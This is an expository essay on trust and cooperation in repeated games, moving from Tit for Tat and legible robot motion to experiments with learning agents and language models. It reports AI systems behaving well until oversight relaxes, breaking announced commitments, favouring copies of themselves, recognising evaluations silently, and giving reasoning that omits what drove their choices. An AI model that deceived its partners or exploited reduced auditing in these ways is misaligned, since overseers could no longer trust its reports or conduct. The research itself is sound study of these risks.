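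A known end date removes the reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by the same backward reasoning that Faulkner used against Hardin. It doesn't do so in the Stag Hunt, because hunting stag is a best response to a partner who hunts stag, even in the last round. Theorists usually avoid a known end date by making the end random. With a 98% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts 50 rounds on average, but the players never know during a round whether it is the last.

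Even when the players know which round is the last, uncertainty about the partner's strategy can keep cooperation going for a while. Suppose two rounds remain, and Row thinks its partner either plays Tit for Tat or always defects. Against Tit for Tat, Row gets 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating once more and then defecting, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once more gets Row 1 point less than defecting twice. Row should therefore cooperate until the final round if it thinks Tit for Tat is more than 1/3 likely.

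Mistakes do more harm when retaliation is harsher. If each agent defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, permanent retaliation ends cooperation after about 50 rounds on average. After a single mistake, two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting until another mistake restores cooperation or makes both defect. In a long enough game, they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25 points each per round, however rare the mistakes are. Axelrod (2001), in *Tit-for-tat Strategies*, accepts that the strategy is too sensitive to misunderstandings.

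Forgiveness helps, but too much of it makes defection profitable. If an agent overlooks a fraction *f* of defections, its partner gains 2 by defecting once and loses 3(1 − *f*) on average in the next round. Defecting stays unprofitable for a very patient partner if *f* is at most 1/3. The ε program had the same limit for the same reason.

### Why clarity helped Tit for Tat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tit for Tat won. It won again in a second round with many more entries, although every entrant knew the first results. In his essay *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod lists four properties that tended to make a program successful. Such a program cooperated as long as the other player did, retaliated against an unprovoked defection, then forgave, and behaved clearly enough for the other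 player to recognise its pattern and adapt.

Clarity is a strength for Tit for Tat, though a tennis player with a clear pattern loses points. Tit for Tat can't outscore its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. According to Axelrod's 1984 book, *The Evolution of Co-operation*, it won tournaments by getting other players to cooperate, which it could do because they could understand it.

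The partner has to learn how much its choice affects the agent's next move. Let *x* be the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and *y* the probability that it cooperates after its partner has defected. By cooperating now, the partner gives up 1 or 2 points but raises the chance that the agent cooperates in the next round by *x* − *y*. For Tit for Tat that difference is 1, and the partner can discover this by defecting once as a test. An agent with a more complicated rule may retaliate just as reliably, but if the partner can't see the connection, the partner will conclude that *x* and *y* are about equal and that it might as well defect, which hurts the agent however sensible its rule is.

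A partner that never defects against Tit for Tat never sees it retaliate. After 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, Tit for Tat has the same record as an agent that always cooperates.

### Predictable action and legible action

Predicting an agent's next action is a different task from inferring its goal, and an agent that makes one easier can make the other harder. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) drew this distinction for robots that work alongside people. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict, although other researchers had often treated legibility as a result of predictability.

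Suppose a robot is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together. An observer who knows which cup is the goal expects the robot to reach straight for it. But for most of the way, the straight paths to the two cups look much alike. If the robot swings out to the side, its path is less expected but reveals the goal sooner.

Dragan and colleagues model the observer as assuming that the robot avoids unnecessary effort. For each possible goal, the observer adds the effort of the path so far to the least effort needed to finish, then subtracts the effort of the best path from the start. The result is the detour, and the probability of a goal falls exponentially as its detour grows. Suppose the robot is reaching for one of two cups, which the observer considers equally likely at first. Partway along a straight reach for the left cup, the detour might be 0 for the left cup and 0.2 for the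 right. The observer would then be 55% sure of the left cup, from 1/(1 + e^−0.2). If the robot has swung out to the left instead, the detours might be 0.3 and 1.5, and the observer would be 77% sure. The robot has used 0.3 in extra effort to make its goal clear earlier.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that people inferred a robot's goal better when it exaggerated its motion within a certain range. Beyond that range, the motion confused them and they became less confident about what the robot intended.

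Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, measured how much worse a simulated agent performs its task when it acts legibly. The agent had to pass through tunnels without hitting obstacles, while walking as much as possible on cells of its own colour. They added a bonus for actions that would help an observer tell the agent's policy from the policies for other colours, and increased the weight of that bonus.

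| Weight on legibility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility score | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Tunnels completed | 99% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |

The agent raised its score from 0.30 to 0.48 while the share of tunnels it completed fell by only 4 percentage points. Gaining the last 0.03 lowered that share by another 8 points. The observer was a model with the same structure as the agent, so the scores don't show how well a person would have understood the agent.

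An agent that acts less efficiently to make its goal clear may still help its team. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, paired a simulated leader that knew the order in which to collect food with a follower that had to infer it. Neither could pick up an item alone. Pairs with a legible leader, whose actions made its target easier to infer, finished at least as fast as pairs whose leader took the most efficient actions. On the larger grids, the follower of a legible leader identified each target 8 to 17 steps sooner.

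The advantage shrank when the pair had opponents. Faria and colleagues had two hunters chase seven prey. On the smallest grid, pairs with a legible leader took about 90 steps to catch them all, and other pairs took 113. On the two larger grids, the pairs did not differ significantly. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who spends time signalling gives the prey time to group together. They also warn that transparency may help opponents organise. This experiment couldn't test whether opponents would read the signals, because the prey only tried to stay as far as possible from both hunters.

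Knowing an agent's goal is more useful for predictive trust than having a list of its acts, because it helps a partner predict what the agent will do in new situations. But the observer in Dragan's model assumes that every detour reflects the agent's real goal, so an agent that bends its path to suggest a false goal will be just as convincing as an honest one.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

To learn from a partner's record, an agent must find out what the partner did, which can take effort. A buyer may need hours to check whether an online seller has sent a fake. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that people use trust to avoid working out every way a dealing might go. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. They define trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that an agent that trusts its partner checks the partner's actions less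 often.

They prefer this definition because experimenters who use the Trust Game count sending money as trust, and so can't ask whether trust causes cooperation. By their definition, an agent that plays Tit for Tat and checks every round cooperates without trust. An observer also doesn't need to know anything about an agent's thoughts to measure how often it checks, which is convenient if the agent is a language model. Their definition is narrower than predictive trust, which also covers reliance in a single dealing with nothing to check until it is over.

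Han and colleagues introduced the model for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Checking whether a partner cooperated reduces an agent's payoff by 0.25 each time. The trust-based strategies track how many more times the partner has cooperated than defected, and change their behaviour when this difference reaches a trust threshold of 3. The last column shows the results of the model's formulas for a game of 50 rounds.

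| Strategy | Rule | Average payoff against a trust-based cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Never checks | 1.00 |
| Always defect | Never checks | 0.04 |
| Tit for Tat | Checks every round and copies the partner's last act | 0.75 |
| Trust-based cooperator | Plays Tit for Tat up to the threshold, then cooperates and checks a quarter of the time; returns to Tit for Tat for good if it catches a defection | 0.93 |
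| Trust-based defector | Cooperates up to the threshold, then always defects | 0.21 |

Checking uses up a quarter of the gains from cooperation between two Tit for Tat players, but only about 7% between two trust-based cooperators. To see which strategies would spread, Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents that tend to copy more successful agents and occasionally try something new. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced an agent's payoff by up to about 0.3. Tit for Tat did equally well when checks didn't reduce payoffs, but declined quickly as the reduction grew. When the reduction was large, constant defection was the most common strategy, but agents still cooperated more than in populations without the trust-based strategies.

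### Building trust in order to exploit it

The trust-based defector cooperates until its partner starts checking less often, then defects. Since a trust-based cooperator checks a quarter of the time, the defector gets away with about four defections on average and earns 8 from them. An honest partner earns nearly 1 in each of the 47 rounds that remain, so defecting earns less overall.

By the model's formulas, the defector does better than an honest partner once a trust-based cooperator checks less than about once in 29 rounds. In the simulations, trust-based cooperation did best at an intermediate rate of checking. Agents that checked too often wasted effort, and agents that checked too rarely lost population share to trust-based defectors, or to Tit for Tat if checking took little effort. When checking took little effort and trusting agents rarely checked, the population cooperated less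 than it would have without the trust-based strategies.

Exploiters also did well when the stakes were high and the relationship was short. Han and colleagues multiplied the game's payoffs by up to 1,000 while keeping the cost of a check the same. In games of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, trust-based defectors were by far the most common and trust-based cooperators almost vanished. In longer games, trust-based cooperators remained the most common even at high stakes, because many rounds of cooperation made up for the few in which they were exploited.

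These exploiters have an unrealistic advantage because both trust-based strategies use the same threshold, so the defector knows exactly when its partner stops checking every round. A real exploiter would have to find this out, and a careful truster could keep its threshold secret. Here again, an agent wants its partner to predict that it will cooperate and retaliate, but not when it will check. Perret and colleagues compare the trust-based defector to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. In this comparison, the cost of a check represents the cost of auditing.

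### Other games, and agents that make mistakes

Perret and colleagues extended the model to the Stag Hunt and to Snowdrift, which has the same order of payoffs as Chicken. Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games, but it didn't always increase cooperation.

| Game | Effect on cooperation without errors | Effect with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Clear increase | Increase, largest when 2–3% of acts are mistakes |
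| Snowdrift | Small | Increase |
| Stag Hunt | Little or none | Increase |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that always cooperate are easily exploited and nearly disappear, so cooperation depends on agents that check on their partners. In the Stag Hunt, conditional strategies are needed only to get cooperation started. Once most agents hunt stag, those that always cooperate do well without losing payoff to checks, and it matters little whether the others check every round or only sometimes.

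Mistakes change this because an agent doesn't retaliate against a lapse it doesn't see. If a well-meaning partner defects by accident in 2% of rounds, an agent that checks every round has a 61% chance of seeing at least one lapse over 47 rounds, while one that checks a quarter of the time has a 21% chance. Checking less often therefore works as a kind of forgiveness. Constant defection still spread as mistakes became more frequent, but trust-based cooperation remained common even when 5% of acts were mistakes.

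After the threshold, checking in 4% of rounds instead of 25% increased cooperation in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents can safely be more trusting when their partners have less to gain by betraying them.

The model fixes the threshold and the rate of checking in advance, and an agent that has lost trust never regains it. So the simulations show that this way of trusting can survive, but not that agents would adopt it if they could adjust their vigilance. Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. Perret and colleagues cite a repeated Trust Game in which investors had to pay to learn what the trustee had done. The investors checked less than when the information was free, and less in later rounds than in earlier rounds.

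### Forecasts too simple to include the threat

An agent can also simplify its forecast to save effort, but this can destroy cooperation. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) studies a long line of players, each of whom plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with the next. A player loses θ (between 0 and 1) by cooperating and gains 1 if the next player cooperates. Each player sees only what the previous player did.

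Let *x* again be the probability of cooperating after cooperation, and *y* the probability of cooperating after defection. By cooperating, a player gains *x* − *y* on average but gives up θ. If *x* − *y* were larger than θ, everyone would cooperate whatever the previous player had done, so *x* − *y* would be zero, a contradiction. If it were smaller, everyone would defect. So cooperation requires *x* − *y* = θ, which makes players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and therefore willing to base their choice on what the previous player did. For example, players might always cooperate after cooperation and cooperate with probability 1 − θ after defection. This is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the long run.

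Spiegler then replaces exact forecasts with coarse ones, of the kind that machine-learning methods produce when they penalise complexity. A forecaster sorts situations into groups and predicts the average behaviour in each group. It chooses the grouping that minimises its average squared error plus a penalty *c* for every group. With a single value of θ there are only two situations to sort, "the last player cooperated" and "the last player defected". If a share *q* of all acts are cooperative, merging the two adds *q*(1 − *q*)θ² to the squared error and saves *c*. The forecaster keeps them apart only if

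*q*(1 − *q*)θ² ≥ *c*.

When everyone cooperates, *q* is 1 and the left side is 0. There are no defections, so a forecaster loses no accuracy by ignoring how players respond to them. But a player who uses the merged forecast expects the same treatment whatever it does, so it defects. Cooperation can survive only if defections are common enough to be worth modelling. The condition gives these limits when θ is 1/2.

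| Penalty for each group | Highest sustainable share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.0625 | 50% |
| above 0.0625 | 0% |

Cooperation can be harder to sustain when players give up less by cooperating (a smaller θ). The equilibrium response to a defection is only as large as θ, so when θ is small the forecaster has little to gain by noticing it. With a penalty of 0.04, players can sustain 80% cooperation when θ is 0.5 but none when θ is 0.3.

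Coarse forecasts do more damage when the cost θ varies between settings. If players respond to defection almost identically at costs of 0.50 and 0.55, a forecaster will merge the two cases. But each cost requires its own exact gap between *x* and *y*, and a merged forecast can't produce both. Spiegler proves that, except at coincidental cost values, players can't cooperate at *m* different costs if 2*cm*³ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that forecasters assign situations that never arise to the group with the most similar behaviour. With a penalty *c* of 0.0005, players can cooperate at no more than 10 costs, even if 100 are possible. As the number of possible costs grows, the overall rate of cooperation falls to zero.

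The result depends on players being exactly indifferent. Spiegler acknowledges that the usual reason to penalise complexity is that a forecaster has limited data, but his forecasters have unlimited data. With a limited sample, a player's estimate of *x* − *y* would almost never equal θ exactly, so the player would strictly prefer one act and stop responding to what the last player did. Spiegler therefore treats the penalty as a stand-in for a more detailed model that he can't solve, and leaves open whether the conclusion holds for other repeated games.

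The reduced-monitoring and coarse-forecasting models give opposite results about saving effort because their agents save effort in different parts of the decision.

| | Reduced monitoring | Coarse forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets | The same two agents, many times | Each player and its successor, once |
| Seeing the partner's last act | Costs effort | Free |
| Modelling how others respond | Not needed | Carries a penalty |
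| How agents choose | They follow one of five fixed rules and copy successful agents | They play a best response to their forecast |

A trust-based cooperator that checks less often still retaliates when it catches a defection. Its partner doesn't have to foresee the retaliation, because agents that provoke it earn less and others stop copying them. Spiegler's players have no fixed rules, so retaliation can deter them only if they forecast it, and they stop forecasting it when it becomes rare. If agents choose by forecasting, as predictive trust assumes, a long period of cooperation can leave them unaware that defection would be punished. A Tit for Tat player facing such a forecaster would need some way other than retaliating to make its rule known.

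## Experiments with artificial agents

Artificial agents may cooperate because each predicts how the other will respond, because training made them generous to everyone, or because they favour agents like themselves. These causes can lead to identical choices. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the agents can predict, or whom they think they are dealing with, and see whether they still cooperate.

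### Agents that learn to infer their partner

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Training rewarded each network only for its own payoff.

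A learning agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent that followed five randomly drawn probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round, and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers didn't tell the learning agent which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work that out during play.

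The experiments used two learning methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard method that makes a network more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than expected. In the second, the network explicitly learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, its partner's moves and the payoffs. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the option that does better in the simulation. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

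To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the training into stages. They first trained an agent against simple opponents only. Within a single game, it inferred how its opponent behaved and moved to a best response. It could do this without changes to its network because it had learned to adjust its play to the history of moves. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping the larger share of the gains.

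With these payoffs, suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 per round, while the extorter gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A partner that always defects gets 0. A patient agent that plays a best response therefore cooperates and accepts the smaller share. It is open to extortion because it notices how the extorter responds. The extorter would gain nothing from an agent that always defected.

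If two agents both followed this rule without changing it, they would soon defect in the same round and never cooperate again. But learning agents do change, and each one faces a partner that rewards cooperation. Always cooperating with such a partner earns 0.6 per round instead of roughly 0. When Weis and colleagues paired two trained extorters and let them keep learning, the agents cooperated more as each game went on, and more from one stage of training to the next. In the mixed pool, the simple opponents keep the agents adapting, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and the learners' attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation.

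The researchers also removed parts of the set-up to test whether the agents would still cooperate. In one version, they told each agent at the start whom it faced, giving it either the simple opponent's probabilities or a signal that its partner was another learner. In the other, they removed the simple opponents. In both versions, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

The version with labels is more revealing because the agents knew more about their partners than before and still stopped cooperating. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent with this information doesn't need to infer anything from its partner's behaviour. Its partner therefore can't influence it by behaving differently. The result also counts against shared identity as the cause of cooperation, since these agents defected even when they knew they were facing another learner.

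Removing the simple opponents was a less controlled test for the predictive agents, because the researchers also replaced the games used in early training with random moves. Either change could have caused cooperation to collapse. But the A2C agents also defected, and for them the researchers removed only the simple opponents.

This is good evidence that prediction can cause cooperation, though the process is fragile. Some pairs of A2C extorters began to cooperate and later went back to defecting. The agents also played a fixed 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as close enough to an endless game for networks this small. More capable agents might reason backwards from the last round and defect.

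### Predicting from what others report

An agent can also predict a partner it has never met if other agents pass on what they know. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this without telling them what a good reputation is. In their main game, a donor can give up a small amount so that a recipient gains more. Ten agents meet in random pairs for 50 rounds. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shares its scores with its neighbours in a network.

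The COOPER method has one module that combines the neighbours' scores and another that revises a partner's score after a meeting, using the last two meetings with that partner. The agents learn both modules and a policy for acting on the scores from their payoffs. Training also pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores, which helps the agents settle on a common standard.

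In the main comparison, donating took 0.1 from the donor and gave the recipient 0.5, and all agents were neighbours. Agents trained with PPO, a standard method with no reputation system, ended up defecting. Song and colleagues also tested LR2, an earlier method that multiplies an agent's payoffs by a factor that rises with its reputation. COOPER agents cooperated more than agents trained with either method. Song and colleagues attribute LR2's lower cooperation to its multiplier, which applies to losses as well as gains. The loss from an unreturned donation is halved for an agent with a neutral reputation but counts in full for one with a perfect reputation.

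These methods differ in several ways, so removing one module at a time better tests whether the information matters. COOPER agents cooperated much less without the neighbours' scores. Without the module for direct experience, they never learned to cooperate, because the gossip was no longer connected to what anyone had done.

Song and colleagues also put one COOPER agent among nine that defect unless their partner's score is above 0.5. Without the COOPER agent, all nine would defect. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until its score passed the threshold, after which its partners cooperated with it. It then gave them better scores, and they began to cooperate with each other. In another group, which included two agents that always cooperate, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with those two than with partners that watched its reputation, a distinction that a generous agent would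 have no reason to make.

The behaviour the agents learned when they trained only with each other is harder to interpret. When all the agents were neighbours, they tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with partners they had just defected against. Most reputation rules that theorists have studied instead favour partners who cooperated last time. The agents used information about the past, but they weren't simply cooperating with whoever seemed likely to cooperate.

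### What language models announce and what they do

Language models are trained on human writing before an experiment begins, so they may cooperate before they have predicted anything. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, found signs of this in GPT-4. It sent an average of $6.90 out of $10 when the recipient could return money and $6.30 when the recipient couldn't, whereas people sent $6.00 and $3.60. The chance of a return therefore explains little of what GPT-4 gave. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that language models, like people, cooperate more when they may meet their partner again, but respond less than people to changes during the game.

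*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether more recent models do what they announce. Five agents, each told to maximise its own outcome, played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a non-binding choice to the group, and made its actual choice after hearing all the announcements. An announcement counted as broken if the agent then chose something else, and as broken by design if the private plan had already differed from the announcement.

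The agents played six games. In the Diner's Dilemma, they split a restaurant bill equally. In El Farol, they choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice. The others were a shared fishery, a public goods game and the Weakest Link, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. The table shows each model's range when all five agents used the same model.

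| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishery) | 98.6% (El Farol) |

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in the model's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of its breaks appeared in the plan. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice.

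An agent can be predictable even when its announcements are false. In the Diner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but ordering the expensive dish is the dominant strategy. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2.00 each. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and got 2.99 each. A partner who noticed either pattern could have predicted the orders with at least 96% accuracy by expecting the opposite of each announcement. Predictive trust depends on what an agent orders, so the Llama agents were reliable partners here despite their false announcements.

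Honest announcements didn't lead to cooperation either. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. But they ordered the expensive dish in every round and never got more than 2. Each could now predict the others' orders accurately, but this gave none of them a reason to order differently.

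Llama did badly among other models. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 among four GPT agents, which got 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which got 2.62 each. These figures are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one about 30% of the time among GPT agents and about half the time among Claude agents.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as talk. If so, Llama lost because it predicted badly. But in the all-Llama groups, each agent still ordered the cheap dish after the others announced the expensive one. A habit of ordering the cheap dish whatever the others announce would explain both results. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to hold the other agents' orders fixed and vary only their announcements.

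### Telling the causes of cooperation apart

During a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some OpenAI agents appeared to give up their own chance of completing a task to help the group. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that such agents may value the group's success in itself. They may also help because similar agents share their goals, or because copies of the same model can coordinate easily.

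Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the conditions in which an agent acts. If an agent becomes more generous when future partners can see its choices, it cares about its reputation, because nothing about its present partner has changed. If it treats two partners differently although helping either would bring it the same benefits, something other than those benefits must affect its choices. If its behaviour stays the same when the benefits change, it probably wasn't cooperating to get them.

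Perrault and Wilder applied these tests to GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model received a description of a platform where it earns credits by completing tasks. The platform deducts 10 credits per round for the model's upkeep and shuts the model down if its balance falls below zero. Each model then chose between packages that assigned credits or tasks to itself and to another model. In the basic version, the other model would never learn of the choice.

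The researchers described the other model to GPT-5.6 Sol either as Sol's own "continuation" or as a "fork", in otherwise identical wording. Sol often accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Both partners would be equally easy to predict and equally useful, so Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to concern for a partner that Sol treats as close to itself.

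Two further versions changed the incentives. In one, future partners would see a record of the model's choices. In the other, the researchers told the model that they would repeat the evaluation many times and judge it by its average credits. An agent that cooperates with its copies because it can predict them should cooperate with them more in the second version.

| Model | Choices visible to future partners | Judged on average credits over many runs |
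|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gives partners more credits and more of the tasks they prefer | Cooperates much less |
| GLM 5.3 | Gives more to partners unlike itself | Cooperates less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Little change | Favours its own copies over other models |

Sol and GLM therefore cooperated partly for the sake of their reputation. Being able to predict copies did not seem to be the reason either cooperated with them. Fable was generous to almost everyone in the basic version. It valued a partner's credits as highly as its own and accepted its own shutdown to keep the partner running. It was less protective of a partner that supposedly spent its spare credits on video games.

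Fable's preference for its copies in the last version is the result closest to cooperation through prediction, and Perrault and Wilder describe it as one form of equilibrium behaviour. A simpler possible explanation is that Fable took the average to include its copies' credits. Giving credits to a copy would then raise Fable's own score directly, so Fable wouldn't need to predict what the copy would do.

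The models' own explanations aren't enough to establish why they chose as they did. GLM's written reasoning usually mentioned reputation when reputation had changed its choice. Only summaries of Sol's reasoning were available, and in several cases they barely mentioned the reason that seemed to have changed its behaviour.

### People who deal with machines

People also have to predict machines, and a machine can make this easier by announcing its plans. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and found that one, S++, did well with almost every kind of algorithm. But with people, it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. They then let it exchange messages with its partner, such as proposals, praise and threats, and called the new version S#. These messages are cheap talk, meaning they don't bind the sender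 or directly reduce its payoff.

In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Exchanging messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, for pairs of people and for people paired with S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either kind of pair. S# derives its messages from the strategy it is about to follow, so it usually did what it had proposed. Many people broke their promises or defected after cooperation was well established, which nearly always reduced their own payoffs. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of S# if they had done neither.

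The messages therefore caused much of the cooperation, probably in part by making the next move easier to predict. A Tit for Tat player needs this if its partner has never seen it retaliate. But players could also threaten and praise each other, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowing a partner's plans from the effect of social pressure.

People behave differently when they know their partner is a machine. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that people expected AI partners to cooperate about as much as human ones, but cooperated less with them. Karpus's team called this "algorithm exploitation". *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) reports that it doesn't occur in every culture.

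This finding contradicts the idea that people will cooperate as long as they expect cooperation. That expectation is enough reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many people still cooperate with another person in that single round, so they must have some further reason, which seems to be weaker when the partner is a machine.

People may cooperate with a machine partly out of concern for whoever receives its payoff. In an online experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that participants returned a machine's favours more when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people cooperate with language models as they do with other people if the models act fairly, but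 not if they act selfishly or altruistically. Perhaps people expect an altruistic machine to keep giving no matter how they act.

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If all the players reason this through and expect the others to do the same, they all pick 0. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Practice may explain part of this change, because the students always played against people first.

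Eleven students picked 0 against the models. Six explained that the models would reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize. So the evidence that people expect cooperation from language models comes from four students, in a game where cooperating can't increase the total prize. Both models, which are now old, picked 50, so these four students were also wrong about them. The mistake didn't hurt their result, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50.

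### What games with known payoffs leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the payoffs, so they knew which choice was cooperative and how large the temptation to defect was. Someone who relies on a deployed agent often doesn't know what that agent gains from each option, and may not even know which options it has. An experiment that shows how the agent behaves when given a goal in a prompt can't provide this information.

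It is also unclear whether the stated payoffs matter to a language model. Perrault and Wilder note that a model can't receive money and might not want it, so their results depend on whether it plays along with a story about credits. They found that the framing of the task and the role it suggests can greatly change a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates of broken announcements to estimate how often deployed systems deceive.

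As in safety tests, a model may recognise the game as a test without mentioning it. GLM called the situation a test or simulation in 19% of the basic version's responses that the researchers examined, and in only 46% when the prompt stated outright that this was an evaluation.

Experiments also test only a limited set of partners. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama did better than GPT-5.2 among copies of itself but much worse in mixed groups, and neither result could have been predicted from the other. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing each combination of models before deploying it.

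## Whether trust can replace shared values

Shared goals remove the temptation to betray a partner. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma care only about the sum of the two original payoffs. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is dominant. In the Trust Game, a trustee with the same concern gets 40 by honouring trust and 0 by betraying it. But even agents with identical goals can fail to cooperate if they predict each other badly.

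### Identical goals, different beliefs

Suppose the two hunters in the Stag Hunt belong to one family and care only about how much food they bring home together. They get 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. A hunter who thinks his partner will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from hunting stag and 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from hunting hare, so he should hunt stag if *p* is above 3/8. Sharing a goal halves the threshold, which was 3/4 when each hunter cared only about his own food. But two hunters who each think the other is only 30% likely to hunt stag will still hunt hare.

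A disagreement about facts can even recreate the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the epistemic prisoner's dilemma, two doctors both want only to cure as many patients as possible. One is 99% sure that an epidemic is malaria, the other is 99% sure that it is bird flu, and neither can persuade the other. The first can order 5,000 doses of the malaria drug or 10,000 of the flu drug. The second can order 5,000 doses of the flu drug or 10,000 of the malaria drug. The table shows how many useful doses each doctor expects, given that doctor's own beliefs.

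| | Colleague orders the drug you believe in | Colleague orders the drug he believes in |
|---|---|---|
| You order the drug he believes in | 10,000 | 150 |
| You order the drug you believe in | 14,850 | 5,000 |

Each doctor does better by ordering the drug he believes in, whatever the other does, so the patients get 5,000 useful doses instead of 10,000. The same happens whenever each doctor is more than 2/3 sure of his own diagnosis. If the doctors could pool their evidence and agree on a probability, the dilemma would disappear.

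Agents may also share a goal without knowing it. For example, two relief organisations with the same goal might each hold supplies worth 1 in their own region and 2 in the other's. Each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other shares its goal and a 60% chance that the other would waste any supplies it had. Each expects its supplies to be worth 0.8 if it hands them over and 1 if it keeps them, so both keep them. By its own estimate, each gets a total value of 1.4 from the two sets of supplies, but exchanging them would have given 2.8.

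*Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) studies players who are unsure whether their partner is honest or strategic. When both think honesty unlikely, they are in something close to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player becomes less willing to cooperate as the other becomes more willing. When both think honesty likely, the game is more like a Stag Hunt, and each becomes more willing to cooperate as the other does. Differences between the players' beliefs therefore push them towards defection in the first situation and towards cooperation in the second.

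### The honesty box

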